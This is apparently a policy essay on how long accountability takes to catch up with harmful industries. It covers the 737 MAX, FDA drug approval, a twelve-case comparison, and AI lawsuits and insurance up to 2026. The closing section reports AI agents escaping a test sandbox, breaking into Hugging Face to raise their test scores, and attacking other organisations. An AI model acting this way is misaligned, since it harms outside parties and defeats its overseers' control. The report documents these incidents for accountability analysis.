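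The FAA never lost any of its legal powers, but when it certified the plane, it knew too little about MCAS to use them well.

In December 2020 Congress passed a reform that kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve the people in a manufacturer's unit, and cannot hand over the review of a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions, including how quickly pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The law also paid for more FAA engineers and protected employees who report problems. Congress could have ended delegation altogether, but the FAA would have needed to hire many more engineers, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the old arrangement.

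Congress soon relaxed part of the reform. The law had required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern system of cockpit alerts, but Congress waived the requirement for two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting approval. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA limited Boeing's production and sent in more inspectors. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new planes, a job the FAA had taken back after the crashes.

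### Did the drug law of 1962 cost lives?

Critics of the FDA say it knows too little about a different kind of harm, the illness a drug would have prevented if patients had received it sooner. After Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked, the average review grew from about seven months in 1962 to thirty months in 1967.

Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted the car safety standards, published the best-known attack on the 1962 drug law in 1973. He found that about 41 new drugs a year reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He reasoned that if the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, doctors would have wasted less money on drugs they later abandoned, but he saw little sign of that. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions.

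The same year, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Of the new drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971, 77 were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. When both countries got a drug, Britain usually got it first. Wardell called the difference the "drug lag".

Peltzman's comparison overstates the law's effect, because the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the law, then the law roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug, which is a large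 effect but smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

He was probably wrong about useless drugs. The 1962 law also made the FDA review medicines it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had kept prescribing many of them for years. Getting new drugs sooner also didn't always help British patients. The heart drug practolol, which the FDA never approved, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged many people's eyes and abdomens before its maker withdrew it.

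Delay and haste both kill people, and which kills more depends on how long the extra checking takes. Suppose ten good drugs would each save 500 lives a year, and an eleventh would kill 3,000 people before anyone noticed. If six more months of testing exposed the bad drug, 3,000 people would be saved, but 2,500 others would die waiting for the good ones. If the testing took a year, 5,000 would die waiting. An official who approves the bad drug can expect a scandal, while the people who die waiting for the good ones seldom know they could have been saved. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were an exception. They knew what they were waiting for, and protested outside the FDA.

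In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 with no change in the standard of proof, which means a shortage of staff had caused much of the delay. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs the FDA later withdrew. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems afterwards, which suggests some reviewers rushed.

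### What seems to sustain a regime

The law on drug fees expires every five years, as Romano would like, and Congress has renewed it each time. Expiry works here because a lapse would hurt both sides, since the FDA would have to dismiss reviewers and companies would wait longer for approval. In 2007 Congress used the renewal to give the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The disadvantage is that the FDA has to negotiate its targets with the companies that fund it.

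Few regulators offer companies anything they want so much. In its budget for 2012, the Obama administration asked for $308 million for the CFTC, which had just taken on the swaps market, and Congress provided $205 million. Congress had tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from budget disputes by funding it through the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half. Steady funding therefore depends on political support as well as on how Congress arranges it.

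A regulator needs its own engineers as well as money, and it needs regular information even when there is no crisis. With money alone, the FAA would still not have known what MCAS could do. Swap traders now have to report their contracts continuously, so officials no longer depend on an inquiry held after the losses.

Somebody also has to notice when a rule weakens and have a reason to object. Coffee calls the prevention of financial crises a "political orphan", because even groups that represent investors may prefer easier lending. Air safety has more defenders, including pilots' unions. Relatives of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes campaigned for the 2020 law and opposed the waiver two years later. Congress granted the waiver, but in return it required Boeing to add safety equipment to the whole MAX fleet.

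## Which conditions went with closing the gap?

Rules last longer when an organised group keeps defending them, but whether and how soon an industry gets effective rules seems to depend on other things too. Disasters, insurers, lawsuits and leaked documents each help to explain one or two of the cases so far. Comparing twelve industries shows which of these explanations also apply to other cases.

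### Twelve cases and eight conditions

All the cases in the table are American, and "factory boilers" means those in Massachusetts. The lag normally runs from the first credible evidence of harm to closure, but some of the starting dates are debatable. The lag for factory boilers starts in 1866, when Hartford began selling inspections, and the lag for medicines starts in 1906, the year of the Food and Drugs Act. Nuclear power has a lag of zero because private companies needed a federal licence from the start. For the three open cases, the lag starts in the year Facebook admitted teenagers, the year a court ruled on Timberline's software licence, and 1998, when cities first sued gun makers, though people knew long before then that guns were dangerous.

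The choice of dates can greatly change the measured lag. Asbestos has a lag of 45 years here, while Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* counts 126, from Lucy Deane's warning in 1898 to the 2024 ban.

Harm counts as traceable if a victim could usually show whose product caused it. An organised payer is an insurer, employer or government that loses its own money because of the harm. Internal evidence means outsiders could see what the companies knew. The firms that gain from rules may be in the same industry or a neighbouring one. Each entry describes the years just before the gap closed or, where it is still open, 2026.

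| Case | Lag in years | Focusing event | Traceable harm | Known fix | Drafted remedy | Organised payer | Internal evidence | Firms that gain | No statutory shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 36 (1816–1852) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factory boilers | 41 (1866–1907) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | 8 (1919–1927) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
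| Cars | 42 (1926–1968) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Medicines | 32 (1906–1938) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | 52 (1924–1976) | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | 0 (1954) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Asbestos | 45 (1930–1975) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
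| Tobacco | 59 (1950–2009) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Social media | Open after 20 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Software | Open after 26 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Firearms | Open after 28 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Leaded petrol is marked "no" for a focusing event because the Bayway poisonings happened half a century before the gap closed. Asbestos is marked only "partly" for internal evidence because lawyers obtained the most damaging letters in 1977, when American asbestos use was already falling.

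The next table compares the nine closed cases by average lag. It counts "partly" as "no", which is crude but makes the patterns easier to see.

| Condition | Closed cases with a "yes" | Their average lag | Average lag of the other closed cases | Open cases with a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | 3 of 9 | 36 | 34 | 2 of 3 |
| Traceable harm | 5 of 9 | 23 | 50 | None |
| Known fix | 5 of 9 | 41 | 28 | None |
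| Drafted remedy | 5 of 9 | 29 | 43 | 1 of 3 |
| Organised payer | 4 of 9 | 27 | 41 | 1 of 3 |
| Internal evidence | 3 of 9 | 33 | 36 | 1 of 3 |
| Firms that gain | 5 of 9 | 27 | 45 | None |
| No statutory shield | 7 of 9 | 37 | 30 | 1 of 3 |

### Harm that people could trace

Traceable harm was the condition most clearly linked to closing the gap. The gap closed faster in all five industries whose victims could usually tell who had injured them than in the other four. That makes sense, because when harm is traceable, victims know whom to sue, insurers know whose premiums to raise and inspectors know which factories to visit. Careful firms can also show that they were not to blame, so they have less reason to defend careless ones.

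But only one year separates the two groups, since factory boilers took 41 years and cars 42, and both starting dates are open to argument. Chlorofluorocarbons, which are not in the table, are also a good counterexample. These gases, once common in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, destroy the ozone layer, and nobody could trace a particular skin cancer to a particular manufacturer. Scientists gave a clear warning in 1974. The European Environment Agency notes that the United States banned the gases in aerosols in 1977, and that governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit them worldwide in 1987. That was 13 years after the warning, quicker than every case in the table except aviation and nuclear power. It helped that substitutes were available or on the way, and that the largest manufacturer expected to sell them.

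### Disasters at home and abroad

Industries that had a focusing event, such as a disaster, shortly before the gap closed took slightly longer to close it, on average, than those that did not. Such an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gap. Cars got federal safety standards without one, and mass shootings have not ended gun makers' legal protection. A disaster can still determine the year a law passes, as in 1852 and 1938, when Congress had long been considering proposals and passed a law within months of people dying. That effect on timing is too small to detect in lags measured in decades.

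Studies of international agreements also suggest that a disaster alone is not enough to close the gap. Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 had led to no treaty, probably because hardly any of the harm crossed a border. Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, even though the agency still existed.

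Chatham House, a London research institute, compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It concluded that four things determine whether a crisis changes how governments manage a risk: how people describe the event, whether someone has recognized authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests align. Three crises are too few to test four factors, but the comparison is more persuasive in its narrower claim that crises speed up existing institutions and processes and rarely create them from nothing.

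Existing institutions seem to matter less within a country. Congress created a corps of steamboat inspectors in 1852 and a car safety agency in 1966. Governments negotiating a treaty have no legislature that can set up an agency by majority vote, so they depend more on institutions that already exist.

A disaster can also change the rules for an unrelated technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that campaigners have used to argue for regulation, includes mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed. In the following years, opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries. AI Impacts says it did not read all of its sources thoroughly, and other events in those years, including the cloning of Dolly the sheep, may also have contributed to the opposition.

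### Fixes and draft laws

Industries with a known technical fix took longer than the rest to close the gap. Knowing how to prevent harm presumably doesn't delay prevention, so ignorance was probably seldom the main obstacle. Leaded petrol is the clearest example. According to the European Environment Agency, an equally effective alcohol additive was available in 1925, and experts judged it cleaner. Companies chose lead anyway, and other countries followed the United States.

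Tobacco is the only case where the gap closed without a technical fix, since nobody has made a safe cigarette. Congress still gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, but that did not make them less deadly. A fix may therefore matter less for whether the gap closes than for how many lives closing it saves.

The European Environment Agency's preface to *Late lessons from early warnings*, its 2001 collection of fourteen histories, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of information. This fits the table, but it is close to circular, because the usual evidence that political will was missing is that nobody acted. The agency's more useful observation is that preventing harm has a definite cost that comes soon and falls on people who know they will pay it, while the harm from doing nothing is vague, comes later and falls on people who may not know they will be affected.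 A manufacturer facing an expensive redesign will therefore lobby against it, but a child who will get cancer in forty years is in no position to lobby for it.

We can learn almost nothing from whether a remedy had already been drafted, because no industry in the table has a "no" for this condition. Campaigners and officials write proposals about nearly every danger. Gun control got further than a proposal when Smith & Wesson signed an agreement in 2000, but customers punished the company for signing.

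### Who loses money and who gains it

The gap seems to close much faster when there is an organised payer or when some firms gain from rules. But both results depend on aviation and nuclear power, the two fastest cases. Without them, industries with an organised payer took longer on average than the others (50 years against 41), and industries in which some firms gained took about as long as the rest (43 years against 45). Traceable harm still seems to help without those two cases, with an average of 36 years where harm was traceable and 50 where it was not.

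Aviation and nuclear power were probably different because they needed the government's help before they could sell much. Airlines wanted beacons and public confidence, and electricity companies wanted a limit on their liability, so the government could ask for something in return. By the time anyone tried to regulate cars or cigarettes, those industries already had millions of customers and needed little from the government.

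Cars and asbestos show that rules can arrive even when no important group of firms wants them. Both took more than forty years.

### Documents, shields and the weakness of courts

Access to internal evidence makes little difference to the average lag. Some harms, such as boiler explosions, were obvious without it. Internal documents matter more when a company can plausibly deny that its product does harm, or claim that customers knew the risk. This was the case with tobacco and social media, where documents helped to change what happened in court.

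Firearms is the only industry in the table with a complete statutory shield from liability. Its gap remains open, but this is a single case. The gap in software also remains open, although software has no comparable shield. A cap on liability partly protected nuclear power, but Congress combined the cap with compulsory insurance, and companies still needed a licence.

A regulator imposed the main duty in eight of the nine closed cases. In the ninth, asbestos, both courts and regulators helped close the gap. Shavell's judgment-proof problem cannot fully explain why regulators played such a large role. His theory suggests that a country of large companies should rely more on courts, because richer companies can pay more in damages. But between 1887 and 1917, American companies became enormous and the country turned to regulators.

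In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain this by arguing that large companies can beat the courts. They can hire better lawyers, delay a trial for years, influence who becomes a judge or pay bribes. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, and an inspector would notice its absence half the time. The table shows how large a penalty has to be before the precaution is worth buying.

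| Rule | When the company pays | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After any accident | $25 million ($1 million ÷ 0.04) |
| Negligence | After an accident, if it skipped the precaution | $20 million ($1 million ÷ 0.05) |
| Inspection | Whenever an inspector finds the precaution missing | $2 million ($1 million ÷ 0.5) |

If the company can escape any penalty by spending $10 million on lawyers and political pressure, it will do so to avoid $20 million in damages but not to avoid a $2 million fine, so the threat of the fine leads it to take the precaution. Inspection works because it uses small, frequent penalties that are not worth fighting. If escaping cost only $1.5 million, none of the three rules would work, and the paper concludes that a government so easily corrupted should do nothing. Larger companies cause larger harm and need larger penalties, but the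 cost of escaping a judge's penalty doesn't rise in proportion, so courts lose control of big companies first.

Some evidence suggests that courts were failing. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research on fatal workplace accidents before the compensation laws, which found that families received eight months' pay on average and about 40% got nothing. The theory also fits the tobacco companies, which outspent smokers in court for decades, but it fits aviation poorly because the early operators were small and asked for regulation themselves.

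The theory is also better at explaining which institution takes over than when it does so. According to the paper, American companies had grown too big for the courts to control years or even decades before the reforms. The paper attributes the timing to angry voters, popular magazines that exposed corruption, and President Theodore Roosevelt. Companies can also influence regulators, as they did with derivatives and the 737 MAX.

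### Changing two of the codings

Software has a "partly" for traceable harm because hackers and careless customers often share the blame. "Yes" would also be reasonable, since everyone soon knew who had caused the CrowdStrike outage. Software would then have traceable harm, a famous disaster and no statutory shield, yet the industry still seldom pays for the losses it causes. Traceability would seem to make the gap close faster in some industries without being enough to close it, which is probably the safer conclusion with either rating.

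Leaded petrol is coded "yes" for having firms that gain, because car makers needed lead-free fuel for their catalytic converters. A stricter coder would count only firms that made or sold the additive, and would code it "no". The average lag for industries with firms that gain would then fall from 27 years to 21, making those firms' support look more helpful. But the number of industries that closed the gap without such firms would rise from two to three, making that support look less necessary.

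### Necessary, helpful, or useful only together

None of the eight conditions is clearly necessary for closing the gap. Six were absent from at least one case where the gap closed. The other two are a drafted remedy, which is too common to tell us much, and the absence of a complete shield, for which the only evidence is the firearms case. Traceable harm is the best candidate for a condition that speeds up closure.

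Comparing the same industry at two dates gives the best evidence about conditions that work only in combination, because more of the background stays the same. In 1838, a steamboat disaster and a well-researched draft bill led to only a weak law. Much the same combination led to a far stronger law in 1852, when many owners wanted regulation. This suggests that a disaster and a draft bill achieve more when part of the industry supports regulation, though boats also had better equipment by 1852.

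Tobacco litigation changed in a similar way in the 1990s, when the companies' documents became public just as the states began to sue. Either development might have achieved much less alone. The states would have found it harder to prove deceit without the documents. Smokers suing on their own would still have run out of money, even if they had the documents.

An alternative to the lead additive in petrol was available throughout, but it made no difference until clean-air rules gave car makers a reason to want lead removed. Patterson's measurements had also changed what scientists believed, so it is impossible to say how much the car makers' interests contributed.

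### Why "predicted" is too strong a word

The table does not show that these conditions predict when accountability will catch up, because anyone filling it in already knows how each case ended. That knowledge makes it easy to rate a remedy "ready" when a law passed and only "partly" ready when one did not.

Some of these conditions may also be results of the gap starting to close. Philip Morris supported FDA control of tobacco after years of defeats had made some kind of regulation likely. Manufacturers accepted a drug law in the 1930s partly because they feared the reaction if they blocked it. In such cases, firms favour rules because they expect them, so their support does little to explain why the rules were coming.

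The conditions also overlap. In all five industries with traceable harm, at least some firms gained from rules or preferred a law to the alternative, so the nine closed cases cannot separate the effects of these two conditions. The link between traceability and speed could also be due to chance. If the nine lags were shuffled at random among the nine industries, the chance that at least one of the eight conditions would separate fast from slow as neatly as traceability does would be up to 9%.

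A different problem is that famous cases can be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 technologies each have a disaster, 30 then get effective rules, and historians write about all 30 but only 10 of the other 70. Someone who reads all of those histories will find that effective rules followed 30 of 40 disasters, or 75%, when the true figure is 30%. *The Trouble with Cases*, a paper on making policy through lawsuits, warns that policymakers make much the same mistake when they treat a few famous cases as typical. Dangers that people dealt with quickly and quietly are even less likely to become famous.

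The European Environment Agency had this difficulty with its 2001 histories because it chose all fourteen from well-known hazards that governments had wrongly thought harmless, and many of the authors had taken part in the events. One had discovered the ozone hole, and another had helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. They knew their subjects very well but were hardly neutral about whether governments should have acted sooner.

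A collection like that also cannot show how often governments regulate something harmless. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest examples in 2001, but found none it considered suitable. For its second volume, in 2013, researchers examined 88 alleged false alarms. The agency reports that only four were genuine false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, or alarms that had never led to regulation. The agency concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

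That goes further than the evidence allows. Critics had complained about all 88 cases, so the result shows that critics often pick bad examples, not what share of all safety rules are mistakes. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The table here can't show how often rules are mistakes either, because every industry in it did serious harm. The conditions that bring good rules sooner might also bring unnecessary ones sooner.

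A better test would start with a long list of technologies, drawn up without regard to what happened to them. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) takes a similar approach to a different question. It compares how strictly Europe and the United States regulated 100 risks, picked at random from a list of nearly 3,000, in each year from 1970 to 2004. The random sample showed no significant difference on average, although famous disputes had led many people to think that one side was generally more cautious.

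A study of accountability could copy that method and include more countries. At least two people would independently code each technology, using only documents available in the year in question and without knowing the outcome. They would record the conditions for every year, which would show whether firms began to support rules before or after a law became likely. The analysis would include industries that still lack effective rules and count each year of delay as evidence. The researchers could then publish forecasts for those industries and later check how many came true.

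## How far have courts, insurers and regulators got with AI?

By December 2026 courts, insurers and regulators had all begun to deal with AI, but none had caught up with it, and nobody knows yet whether they will. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots had been in wide use for four years, about half the time aviation took to get effective rules.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued that the suit sought to restrict protected speech and that product liability law does not apply to services or ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let the case go ahead. She found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that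 the First Amendment barred it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia, says Google and Character.AI's two founders also had to stay in the case.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with her.

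Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

| Case | Who is suing | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
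|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Florida | Megan Garcia | Defective product, negligence | Settled, after a judge refused to dismiss it |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California | Users and families, in 33 suits | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | One judge is preparing them for trial |
| Killing of a mother by her son, federal court | The son's estate | The same | A judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
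| Florida State University shooting, federal court | A woman who blames ChatGPT for encouraging the gunman | OpenAI failed to prevent the shooting | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |
| State suits | Florida and eight other states | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data | Allegations only |
| Campaigners' suits, California | LASST, and four other groups | Illegal hacking, unfair competition | Allegations only |

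Courts have therefore decided only preliminary questions. No verdict against OpenAI over a death or injury had appeared by early December.

Coordination helps the plaintiffs because one judge handles the documents and legal arguments for everyone, while each family keeps its own claim. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee of six for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). If the scientific evidence cost $500,000, as in the asbestos example, each suit's share would be about $15,000.

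The ChatGPT lawsuits may still move slowly. The first verdict over social media addiction came about three and a half years after a federal panel grouped those cases. At that pace, a jury would decide the first ChatGPT case in the summer of 2029, though lawyers who have just finished the case against Meta may move faster.

### What the families have to prove

The coordinated suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical in making the same accusation under several legal theories. It claims strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, then repeats both claims as negligence in case the court decides that ChatGPT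 is not a product.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, and that nobody knows whether they will extend strict product liability to chatbots. Section 230 is less likely to protect OpenAI than it was to protect Facebook, because it covers what other people post, while ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own program.

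Causation will probably be the hardest point. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, say that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that he had told the chatbot about years of earlier suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). That number could also help his parents, because it suggests that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued anyway.

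These cases are easier to trace than asbestos or tobacco cases because the chat records let the jury read every word the person saw, and only one company's product was involved. But the records can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among so many vulnerable people, some would die soon after using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them, or if it prevented more deaths than it caused. So each family has to rely on the details of one conversation.

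The suits over violence also raise the question of whether OpenAI owes a legal duty to people who never used ChatGPT. In the Florida State University case, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American courts seldom require one person to warn of another's crime. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 ruling by California's highest court that therapists must protect people their patients threaten. Whether a company that stores millions of private conversations has a similar duty is a new question, and a ruling that it does would give the company a strong reason to read those conversations.

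In the other case, a man killed his mother and then himself. His estate and hers sued separately, and OpenAI wanted the federal court to wait for the state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, because the state case might not settle every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Courthouse News reports that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He ruled on which court should hear the case, not on who was to blame. At trial, the mother's claim could be harder for OpenAI to defend against than her son's, because nobody can argue that she chose to take the risk.

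### The states sue

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, two months after Meta's settlement, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued the company, each in their own state's courts. They have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the arguments.

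The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, safeguards that users could easily bypass, and what they say was a broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent and designed its chatbots to flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. Iowa separately makes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

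As in the case against Meta, a state that proves deception does not have to prove why any particular teenager died. It can also ask for a penalty for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Arizona's law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If the court counts a false safety claim as one violation, the maximum is $10,000, which OpenAI can ignore. If it counts one violation for each of 100,000 Arizonans who relied on the claim, the maximum is $1 billion.

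OpenAI has reason to settle rather than face nine trials under nine states' laws. But statements about safety are often vague, and a judge may treat some of them as opinions or hopes, which are harder to prove false than a statement about what is in a cigarette. Evidence of what OpenAI knew will matter more, and discovery has hardly begun.

### What insurers have excluded

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers often paid for losses involving it without having charged for the risk. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to how ordinary policies once covered hacking by accident, until insurers excluded it and began selling separate cyber policies.

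The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published three versions of an optional AI exclusion in July 2025, for use from January 2026. Each version removes cover for claims "arising out of" generative AI, meaning systems that are trained on data and can produce text, images, audio, video or code. The table follows a description by ISO's parent company, reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), and adds an invented example for each version.

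| Form | What it removes | Example of a claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel | A shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about a cleaning product |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An advertisement written by AI libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage caused by products or finished work | A shelf collapses because AI miscalculated the load it could bear |

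The words "arising out of" could make an AI exclusion very broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. Courts have not yet settled how strong the connection between the use of AI and the claim must be, but they usually interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

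Insurers have quickly adopted forms that exclude generative AI from coverage. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state records and found 4,078 filings for these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none a year earlier. The filings were in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them were already in force.

Those figures measure how many insurers want the option, not how many customers have lost cover. An insurer usually has to file a form separately in each state, so one company that files two forms across the country accounts for about 100 records. The filings in force average about 47 per state. Once it has filed, an insurer may add the exclusion to a few risky policies or to all of them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer quoted by Jergler, has also seen a sharp rise in filings and expects insurers to start using the forms soon.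 But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still say nothing about AI in their policies, so silent AI is ending more slowly than the number of filings suggests.

### Why AI frightens insurers

Lyons explains the insurers' fear with the example of a factory that uses AI to spot defects. A human inspector's mistake may let one bad part through, but a badly adjusted AI system can pass an entire production run of bad parts before anyone notices, and cause thousands of identical claims.

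AI risks can be harder to insure when many customers could suffer losses at once, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance every year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $14 million. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in the model hurts all of them at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the flaw causes harm. It would need to hold far more money in reserve to sell the same policies.

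Companies that develop AI find it even harder to get enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real amount was much lower. Anthropic has warned potential investors that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four campaign groups that are suing five AI companies, quotes the warning as an admission. This reads somewhat too much into it, because companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of to protect themselves if investors sue. But if the warning is right, even a well-insured AI developer could not pay full damages for the worst accidents.

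### Who sells AI cover

A few insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI failures. Munich Re, a German company that mostly insures other insurers, has sold guarantees since 2018 that pay out if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. They cover legal costs and damages when an AI tool makes mistakes, but only if it has become less accurate since Armilla assessed it, so they might never pay out for a chatbot that was equally dangerous from the start.

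The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco in 2025, has copied the fire insurers' approach to electrical goods. It wrote a safety standard for AI agents, has auditors test a customer's agents against it, and uses the results to arrange insurance. Unlike an electrical switch, an AI agent may behave differently after testing if its developer updates the model.

These policies suit particular tools and customers. Rosanes notes that no "admitted" insurer, meaning one that state regulators have approved to sell its policies, offers a policy that restores the coverage the new exclusions remove. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when insurers excluded hacking.

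AI exclusions put much less pressure on businesses than the loss of terrorism cover did in 2001. A business whose liability policy excludes AI can still show the policy to its bank or clients, few of whom are likely to check whether it covers AI, so for now most businesses can keep using AI without cover.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment it believed was isolated. Without being told to, the agents got out, reached the internet and took information from Hugging Face that helped them score better on the test. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, without knowing who was behind it.

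The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but says similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. Platkin LLP lists further incidents that became public in the autumn, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

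OpenAI did not have to tell anyone about the Hugging Face breach. California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that these apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

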